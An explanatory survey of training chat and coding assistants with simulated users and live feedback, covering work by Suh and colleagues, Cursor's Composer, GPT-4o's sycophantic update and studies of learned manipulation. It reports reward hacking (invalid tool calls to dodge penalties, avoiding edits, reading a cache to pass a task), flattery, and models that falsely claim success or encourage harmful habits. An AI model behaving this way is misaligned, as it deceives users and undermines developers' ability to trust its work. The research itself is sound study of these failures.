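An assistant can practise whole conversations with a simulated user, unlike a recorded one, and find out whether a question helps two messages later. But it learns what works on the simulator, which may not work on people. Suh and colleagues ran the clearest test of how well the learning carries over to people, and their results are discouraging for the most common kind of simulator.

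### The training loop

Their loop is fairly typical.

1. A language model reads a WildChat conversation and summarises what the user wanted, for example to rewrite a text concisely. This is the hidden goal.
2. The simulator, which receives the goal, talks to the assistant, which doesn't. The conversation stops when the simulator ends it or after five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations.
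3. Two judge models read the conversation and the goal, and each scores the assistant from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
4. The assistant has five such conversations from the same starting point, and GRPO makes its replies in the better ones more probable.

Suppose five conversations about moving Dana's meeting score 8, 8, 5, 9 and 5. GRPO subtracts the average, 7, so the replies in the first conversation get +1 and those in the third get −2. It then divides these values by the standard deviation. All the replies in a conversation share its score, so if the assistant asks a good question and then books the wrong day, training discourages the question too.

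Giving the judges the simulated user's goal helps with users who leave without complaining, who were a serious problem in recorded chats. The judges can still mark such a conversation as a failure. But the goal is only a model's guess at what a real user wanted.

The assistant's parameters θ move along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

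where τ is a whole conversation, *R* its reward, and *c* everything up to and including the user's latest message. The user's probabilities don't appear inside the brackets because they don't depend on θ. But they do determine which conversations the average includes, and that is why the simulated user acts as the environment's dynamics, much as simulated physics does for a robot.

If those dynamics are wrong, the assistant can learn the wrong behavior. Suppose it can guess the right week 60% of the time, and the simulated user always answers questions. Asking then always leads to the right booking, so the assistant learns to ask. But if half of real users leave when asked a question, asking succeeds only 50% of the time, and guessing would have worked better.

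Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in the real world. Domain randomisation, a classic remedy from robotics, varies properties of the simulator, such as friction, so that a policy can't depend on any one setting. A developer can vary the personalities of simulated users in the same way.

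### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues compared four simulators built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first follows instructions to play a user. The second does the same but starts with a real user's first message. The third adds a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth also starts with a real first message but was fine-tuned on the user messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. Everything else stayed the same, including the judges and the starting assistants, which were small models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters.

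WildBench tests an assistant's next reply in 1,024 real conversations not used in training. Each conversation has a checklist of about 11 items, and three models that had not served as judges during training decided which items a reply satisfied.

| Simulated user in training | Items satisfied, 3B assistant | Items satisfied, 1.5B assistant | 3B assistant's win rate over the untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|
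| None | 51.1% | 33.5% | – |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 36.1% | 55.4% |
| Role-player, real first message | 56.6% | 37.8% | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 39.1% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 42.9% | 68.4% |

A real first message and varied personas together closed about half the gap between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing, at 13 points, and close to zero in mathematics and coding. This makes sense if practice with realistic users teaches an assistant to work with people but doesn't make it better at solving problems.

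WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator both draw on WildChat, so the benchmark may favour assistants trained with that simulator. This is less of a concern for the study with 283 people. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side, and picked the better reply in each of at least five turns. Against the untrained assistant, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player had a win rate of 51%, about chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator had a win rate of 58%. The fine-tuned simulator's assistant also beat the role-player's assistant head to head, with a win rate of 57%.

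Participants often described the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long when they wanted something brief. They found the assistant trained against the role-player thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

People never judged the assistants trained with the two better role-players, so the study doesn't show that role-playing in general is useless. The assistants people did judge all had 3 billion parameters. A much larger assistant may already cope with vague or impatient users, and might gain less from practising on them.

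### Unfamiliar users and larger simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained against. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, which had learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and which no assistant had met in training. These are the training judges' scores, rescaled to 100:

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with the simplest role-player | Trained with the persona role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
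|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the simplest role-player gained 20 points when tested with that role-player but only 12 with either fine-tuned simulator. Earlier researchers usually tested an assistant only with the simulator it had trained on, which here would have shown the 20-point gain and missed the smaller one. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, assistants trained with a role-player fell behind more quickly in later turns, which resembles the compounding errors of a cloned policy.

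Larger simulators helped only when they had learned from real users. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of WildBench items. Most of the gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the difference between the two smaller simulators could be chance. For the persona role-player, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave 57.7%, a newer model of the same size gave 57.5%, and a newer one with 32 billion parameters gave 59.2%. The paper describes these role-player gains as not statistically significant. That is slightly too strong, because the 32-billion version beat the newer 14-billion one in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, though the effect is small.

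A plausible explanation is that a more capable role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of the variety in real messages. Larger fine-tuned simulators did predict unseen users' words better.

### What role-players get wrong about people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how simulated users differ from real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent uses tools to change flight bookings and shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, kept the same agent, and compared the people with 31 simulators.

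The simulated customers were consistently easier to serve than real people. They tended to give all their details at the start, while people revealed them gradually. They were also more cooperative, more uniform in style, and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they often quietly tried something else where a person would have objected. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them.

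Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six kinds of similarity to people and averaged the results. Four of these concern behaviour. The score for each behaviour is twice the smaller of the people's rate and the simulator's rate, divided by the sum of the two. If people wrote something polite in 20% of messages and a simulator did so in 60%, the simulator would score 2 × 20/(20 + 60) = 50%. The other two compare how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

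The ratings matter for training because some methods use the simulated user's own opinion as the reward. Simulated customers were too generous; GPT-5.1, for instance, overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the scale. Checking the final database with software, as τ-bench does, didn't solve this problem because the results were largely unrelated to how people rated the service.

The comparison has a weakness, since the people were also role-playing. They were paid to follow written instructions about a flight or an order they didn't have. Customers with their own money at stake may be even less patient, which would make the true gap larger.

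### Simulators trained on real people

The fine-tuned simulator above is modelled on UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained it on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's messages, rather than the assistant's, from a short summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict when the user would end the conversation. The conversation about Dana's meeting provides three training examples, one for each of the two user messages and one for the point where the user stops writing.

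The summary of the user's goal has to be vague, because the simulator just repeats a fully detailed one. Without any goal, a developer can't steer the simulator towards a particular task. UserLM is therefore given only the general aim and generates its own wording. Its first messages varied about as much as those of real users, scoring 94.6% on a measure of how little their vocabulary overlaps, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o playing a user.

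Naous and colleagues found that simulated users were better when trained from a model that had only learned to predict text than from one already trained as an assistant. They also report that better assistants make worse simulated users. Assistant training rewards complete, well-organised messages, but people often write incomplete, disorganised ones.

An assistant based on GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics problems when GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. The drop suggests that tests with role-playing models like GPT-4o overstate how well assistants perform, but doesn't prove it, because the score would also fall if UserLM garbled the problems.

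UserLM does less well outside chat. It scored 62.0 on the τ-bench comparison, below most of the ordinary models prompted to play a customer. A likely reason, according to Suh and colleagues, is that a τ-bench simulator must follow instructions thousands of tokens long, whereas a simulator trained on WildChat has learned to work from a brief goal. Customers who want a refund also write differently from people exploring a chatbot.

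Several of the researchers who had measured the gap tried to close it with much broader data in *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They combined 62 datasets containing 21.4 million interactions, including chats with AI, online discussions, role-play and psychology experiments. Where a conversation had no information about who was speaking, a language model wrote a description of the person's role, goal and style. It used only the first 60% of the conversation, so the description couldn't reveal how the conversation ended.

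Zhou and colleagues trained a base model on this collection, used reinforcement learning to make a specialist for each of 23 tests of human simulation, and then merged the specialists into one model with 8 billion parameters. The merged model came first or tied for first on 8 of the 23 tests, more than any frontier model they compared it with. On τ-bench, which was not part of its training, its reactions to the agent's mistakes scored 93.2 for similarity to people, compared with 93.5 for people themselves. This is only one of the six kinds of similarity, but role-players had been noticeably weak at it.

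Reinforcement learning can also damage a simulator. When a language model judged how human the simulator's messages were, the simulator learned tricks that raised its score, and the researchers had to build detectors to discourage them. A simulator trained this way could pass on the judge's standard of human behaviour to every assistant trained with it. OdysSim's results also cover only how well it imitates people, and Suh and colleagues found that a more realistic simulator doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Some measures of realism, such as whether a simulator stopped at the right time, broadly tracked the quality of the resulting assistant, while others, such as word length, didn't.

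### Rewarding a reply for what follows

The loop above gives a whole conversation one score. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score each reply by simulating what might happen next. From the same point in a conversation, they let GPT-4o-mini play the user for a few more exchanges, several times over, and average the results:

$$r(a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(c_t, a_t, \text{future} \mid g)\big]$$

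Here *g* is the user's goal, and *R*\* is task success plus a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code but adds steps nobody asked for, and another asks the user about the details. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply. A test of the code gave both replies zero, since the first reply's code was wrong and the second contained no code. Once the reward included two or three simulated exchanges, the second reply scored much higher, because the simulated user's answer led to correct code.

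Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to help with documents, code and mathematics. They report an average improvement of 18.5% over the same model instructed to ask questions. This is a relative improvement from a low base, with accuracy in mathematics rising from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of code that passed its tests from 11% to 13%. The judge's rating of interactivity rose much more, but the training had directly rewarded that rating.

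The assistant seems to have acquired a general tendency to ask for clarification. When given questions about short texts, a version trained only on coding asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. This is a change in preference by the definition given at the outset, and it carried over, along with its drawbacks, to a kind of task the training hadn't included.

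In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant still raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%, though one participant complained of having to repeat information.

This result is in tension with the 51% win rate in the later study. CollabLLM's simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, was also a role-player, and Suh and colleagues adapted their simplest role-player's instructions from CollabLLM and followed its study design. But the CollabLLM assistant differed in being larger, having a reward that favoured engagement, and having training that included the same kind of task as the test, helping someone write a document. A cooperative simulated user may be good enough for training an assistant to ask useful questions when the reward is designed for that, yet still be a poor guide to how people behave across the full range of chats.

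### Practising on simulated patients

A medical consultation is a harder test, because the patient may reveal the crucial fact only if the doctor asks the right question. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to act as a doctor in consultations of up to 60 turns, with another copy of the model playing the patient.

One simulated patient has swollen lips two weeks after starting lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this swelling. If the agent asks about medicines, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill", and she names it only if the agent asks which one. An agent that decides too early on an ordinary allergy will miss the cause and may not tell her to stop taking the drug.

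A language model generated about 57,000 cases covering 81 conditions. In about 5,000 of them, the patient hides an important fact. Another 2,583 involve difficult or dangerous behaviour, such as playing down the signs of a heart attack and refusing to go to hospital. At the highest difficulty, the patient keeps up the deception for several turns and deflects even direct questions.

After each consultation, judge models compared the agent's conversation and notes with the correct diagnosis and treatment. The maximum reward was 3 points. The treatment plan counted for a third of this, the diagnosis for two ninths, and communication, record-keeping, thoroughness and style for the rest. The developers then subtracted 3 points if the agent recommended something dangerous, enough to cancel a perfect score. They also subtracted points for consultations of more than 30 turns, because without this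 penalty the agent went through very long lists of symptoms.

These are the results on 200 unseen cases with difficult patients:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended something harmful | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

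The same automated rubric provided both the reward and the scores, so the scores mainly show that the agent learned what its training rewarded. On ordinary cases, the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%. The trained agent also still made serious mistakes, missing a warning sign in almost a third of the difficult cases.

Doctors' judgements are better evidence. In a blind comparison on 97 cases written by clinicians, doctors preferred the trained agent to the untrained one overall in 87.6% of cases. Its biggest advantage was in gathering information. Both agents rarely made things up, and did so at about the same rate. The trained agent scored 4.2 and 6.5 points higher on two outside tests of diagnosis, but neither difference was statistically significant.

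Oncologists who reviewed another set of cases noticed that the agent often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a frightened patient. The penalty on long consultations may have encouraged this, even though the simulated patient answers only the first question in a message.

Liévin and colleagues simulated patients by giving a role-player a detailed personality, a list of things to conceal and a set of common mistakes to avoid, including excessive cooperation. They didn't train the simulated patients on recorded consultations. Doctors found 99 of 100 simulated consultations realistic, so careful instructions can apparently remove some of the usual faults. But this shows only that the patients were believable to doctors reading a transcript. Real patients have no set question that makes them reveal a hidden fact, and they may not know which fact matters. No real patients took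 part, and the researchers say that trials in clinics are still necessary.

### What simulation still needs from real people

Simulating users has strong practical advantages. One training run by Suh and colleagues used about 100,000 conversations and took roughly three days on eight processors, six of which ran the simulator and the judges. Recruiting people for that many conversations with each new version of an assistant would be impractical. A half-trained medical agent can also recommend the wrong drug to a simulated patient without harming anyone, and it can be trained on concealed heart attacks far more often than they would come up in any clinic.

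The best chat results still depended heavily on real recordings, which supplied the goals, the opening messages and, in the fine-tuned simulator, the users' manner. A developer with such recordings could also skip the simulator, by showing the assistant real conversations up to some point and rewarding only its next reply. When Suh and colleagues tried this with the same judges, the assistant satisfied 61.0% of WildBench items, almost the same as the 61.5% reached with the fine-tuned simulator and more than with any of the role-players. WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored about one to two points out of 100 higher. People never compared the two assistants, so it is still uncertain whether simulating whole conversations works better than learning from real ones for ordinary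 chat.

Simulation has a clearer advantage when the assistant must do something the recorded assistants seldom did, such as asking a question whose answer matters three turns later. But the simulator is also least reliable in these cases. A simulator trained on WildChat learns from people's responses to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the new assistant, it produces replies those users never received, so the simulator must extrapolate their reactions. The assistant may then learn to exploit errors in the simulated reactions.

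One way to limit these errors is to start from a real conversation and simulate only the next turn or two, but the assistant then can't learn strategies that take more turns to work. Another is to release the improved assistant, record how people respond to it, and retrain the simulator on the new conversations. This resembles DAgger, with the user in place of the demonstrator, but it reintroduces some of the expense and risk that simulation avoids.

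## Rewards from live users: Cursor's Composer and GPT-4o

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model partly on customers' reactions instead of using a user simulator. This removes any doubt about whether the users are realistic, but the model makes its mistakes in people's real work. OpenAI also added customers' reactions to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and in April 2025 it had to withdraw the updated model within days.

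### Tab: learning when to show nothing

Cursor first trained this way with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of reactions to train on. The model also has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions break people's concentration and the next edit is sometimes impossible to predict.

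Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it is worth showing only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

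The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. It learns first from simulated coding sessions, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. A simulated computer can closely match a real one, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a second stage that uses real customers.

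1. Cursor releases the current version and collects billions of tokens of interaction with it.
2. Software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including one based on real sessions by Cursor's own engineers, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

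One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps the exact reward secret, but the measures it uses to compare versions suggest what it can observe. Heule and Katz describe two in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the project after fixed periods. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

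The speed matters because the training method assumes on-policy data, meaning sessions produced by the current version of the agent. Suppose an agent writes long comments in 60 of 100 sessions and short ones in 40, and users are equally dissatisfied with both, so every session gets a reward of −1. Each penalty lowers the probability of what the agent did by an amount proportional to one minus that probability. Now suppose an update has already cut long comments to 40% of sessions. In 100 new sessions, the penalties would cancel, because 40 × 0.6 = 60 × 0.4. If training reused the old sessions, the penalties would total 60 × 0.6 = 36 for long comments and only 40 × 0.4 = 16 for short ones, so training would keep reducing long comments even though users dislike both equally. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as one reason for keeping the data fresh.

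Even fresh data from users is noisy, because a real user makes a request once and sees only one attempt. In a simulation, the agent can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano also says that live training leaves processors idle for long periods and can't create a good agent from scratch, because people won't use a bad agent and so won't give it feedback.

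Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. With live training, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If the undisclosed reward resembles these measures, the test also mainly shows that training increased what it rewarded. Small gains could still add up, because Cursor can repeat the training cycle several times a day.

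### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Both of the reward hacks that Jackson and colleagues describe let Composer escape a penalty by not really attempting the task.

The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, the expected reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An invalid call counts as 0, because a discarded example doesn't change the model. Training therefore made real attempts at hard tasks less likely, and some of that lost probability went to invalid calls, even though nothing rewarded them directly. On a task with an 80% chance of success, the expected reward for trying is 0.6, so the agent still tried.

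Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. In the illustration, a broken call then earns −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for trying. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but this is harmless because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, whereas someone who asks Composer for a repair needs it to make an attempt.

The second hack was subtler, because asking clarifying questions is often good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and Composer learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

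Cursor hasn't published the quirk. A reward that punishes bad edits without rewarding good ones would have the same effect. Here a bad edit costs 1 and a question earns 0:

| Request | Chance that the edit is right | Value of editing if a good edit earns 1 | Value of editing if a good edit earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 40% | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Clear | 95% | +0.9 | −0.05 |

If good edits earn 1, the agent gets the most reward by asking about the vague request and carrying out the clear one. If they earn nothing, it gets the most reward by asking about both, however clear the second is. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through its monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

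Replayed requests and hindsight training on old chats both tended to discourage sensible questions. Composer's live reward encouraged too many questions, even though real people were there to answer them. Whether an agent asks too much or too little therefore depends on how the reward compares asking a question with attempting the task, as well as on how realistic the users are.

### Whether users catch the cheating

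Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, in effect reporting the problem to the developers.

There is some support for this. Cassano says that Composer sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks that earn more reward there but wouldn't help it with a customer. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* reports that tests on live traffic catch cases where the agent's work looks correct to an automated grader but feels worse to developers. In simulated training for a later version, the agent got around one task by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that monitoring software found this, and there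 was no user who could have complained.

But the argument holds only for failures that users notice. People will complain if an agent stalls on a broken command or asks a fifth question. They may reply with satisfaction if it writes a test that can never fail or leaves a security hole. The flawed code may also stay in the project for months because nobody has read it closely, and the agent would then earn any reward given for code that persists. Users didn't complain about most failures in the WildChat logs. Programmers can run their code, so they probably notice more failures than those users did, but not all of them. Even the agent's excess questions were discovered through a chart of edit rates, and Jackson and colleagues mention no complaints about them.

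They also write that if the reward captures what users want, then raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but it is hard to design a reward that captures what users want. Users can also notice what a model does, like it, and still be worse off because of it.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, telling one user who mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal that the idea "has potential". More seriously, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

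OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the several already used in training. (New answers have no votes yet, so presumably a model trained on old votes predicted them.) OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

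An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.64. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The two answers score the same at a weight of 40%. Below that, the new signal might look harmless, and it is useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

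OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which used fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used in the launch decision measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests measure votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for winning votes, so a good result on votes was no evidence against flattery. Testing an assistant only with the simulator used to train it has the same problem.

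Some of OpenAI's expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the winning version, known internally as HH, beat the other candidates partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people and keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

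Complaints began immediately. By Sunday, OpenAI had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This was only a partial remedy because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

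The episode gives Cursor's argument some support, because users did expose the problem within days. But they did it by complaining openly, while the votes and return visits that OpenAI was measuring had favoured the flattering version. People whom a chatbot harms may not complain at all. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases don't show that the thumbs signal caused any of the crises, and several began before the April update. But some of the people involved used the chatbot for many hours every day, which looks like success to anyone counting return visits. (Experiments on simulated users, in the next section, test more directly whether rewarding approval produces manipulation.)

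### What developers changed

OpenAI said that behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, promised to give more weight to its expert testers' impressions, and proposed letting users opt in to an early trial to give direct feedback. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

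OpenAI also changed the reward. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This is better evidence than user ratings would be, because whether users enjoy flattery doesn't affect the sycophancy score.

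OpenAI kept learning from its users. It continuously trains the component that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question, using signals such as users switching models. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure long-term usefulness, but still paid attention to whether people came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

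Meta has published the clearest figures on what such a reward does. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict when a user of Meta's assistant would give a reply a heart. They used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). In an A/B test, a weight of 0.1 on the predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell at both weights, and fell more at the higher one. Safety scores fell by a similar amount at both.

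Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly three more hearts in every 10,000 messages. Training achieved this by making the assistant's tone noticeably more positive in general. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and when training put too much weight on hearts, the model began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor also gave lower scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely reward a refusal.

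A later Meta project used reactions more cautiously, even though its stated goal was engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict five user reactions, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of these predictions, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, and only to help choose which generated answers to train on. Comparisons by trained annotators provided the main reward for reinforcement learning. Seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement in week-long tests. Nie and colleagues say that how to use reactions well as a direct reward is still an open question.

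Cursor's fast loop still seems unusual. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes most use of feedback in the field as passive and offline, with developers extracting it from old logs for the next round of training.

### When feedback comes hours later

Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, users may check on them only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on these longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit.

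If a user gives one verdict every six hours instead of every half hour, there are one-twelfth as many verdicts, and random error in the average reward grows by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Each verdict would have to be much clearer to make up for this. An eight-hour task would also outlast the five-hour cycle, so Cursor would have replaced the version that started the task before it ended, and the data would no longer be on-policy. Cursor has worked to shorten the cycle, but Cassano expects that the company will have to lengthen it again.

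A single verdict also gives little information about which step was responsible. In simulated training, Cursor applies a session's final reward to everything the agent wrote, including the summaries of its earlier work that it writes when it runs out of space. One bad command among hundreds hardly affects that reward, so for Composer 2.5, Cursor added corrections at particular steps. The method is much the same as the hindsight training on chats, with a hint in place of the user's complaint. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint is a list of the available tools, and the correction applies only to that step.

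The method works when something identifies the faulty step, such as an error message about a missing tool. A poor design decision in the first hour produces no error message, and the user may not discover it until weeks later, when the program turns out to be hard to change. By then, any feedback Cursor records will probably reach a different version of the agent.

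## Learned manipulation of simulated users

A user may approve a piece of work on the day the agent finishes it and discover a design flaw weeks later. Approval depends on what the user believes at the time, and the agent can change those beliefs by what it says. Training on approval can therefore teach an agent to mislead people. Researchers have tested this mostly on simulated users, because deliberately training a model to exploit real users would be hard to justify.

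### Why approval rewards influence

Let *c* be the conversation so far, *a* the agent's reply, and *z* the user's state of mind afterwards, including beliefs and mood. If the reward is the user's rating *R*, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_z P(z \mid c, a)\, R(z)$$

The reply's results for the user affect this reward only through *z*. Good work is a reliable way to please users who see those results before they rate the agent, but a convincing claim can work as well on users who don't.

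Suppose the calendar is down when a simulated user asks the model to move Dana's meeting. The simulated user rates "I couldn't reach the calendar" 3 out of 10 and "Done, it's on this Thursday" 9 out of 10, although the meeting hasn't moved. If the model occasionally produces the false reply by chance, the higher rating makes that reply more likely, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

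That lie would work on almost any user, at least until Thursday. Other kinds of influence work only on some people. Suppose 2% of the people who ask a chatbot about a bad habit want an excuse to continue, and the rest want honest advice. With invented ratings out of 10:

| Policy | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone's habit | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
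| Encourages only the 2% | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

A policy that can't tell users apart earns the most by being honest. If it can, it gains 5 points in every conversation with the 2% of users, but only 0.10 points on average, which a developer would hardly notice. Since a neural network can learn different replies for situations it can distinguish, training can change how it treats those users without changing its other replies.

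Encouragement earns the policy more reward when 5*p* > 6(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the user wants an excuse. This means *p* must be above about 55%. If only 2% of users want an excuse, a clue would have to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise *p* that far. If half of all users wanted one, 1.2 times would be enough. Vague hints are therefore unlikely to identify a small minority, but a detailed memory of past conversations could.

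### Therapy, bookings, advice and politics

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this incentive in four simulated settings. The paper calls users "gameable" if harmful replies can win their approval. At first, all the simulated users were gameable.

| Setting | What the simulated user rates highly | What the model learned |
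|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | Good news, although the booking tool has failed out of sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The conversation after taking a risky action, which always feels good | To leave out the dangers, so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

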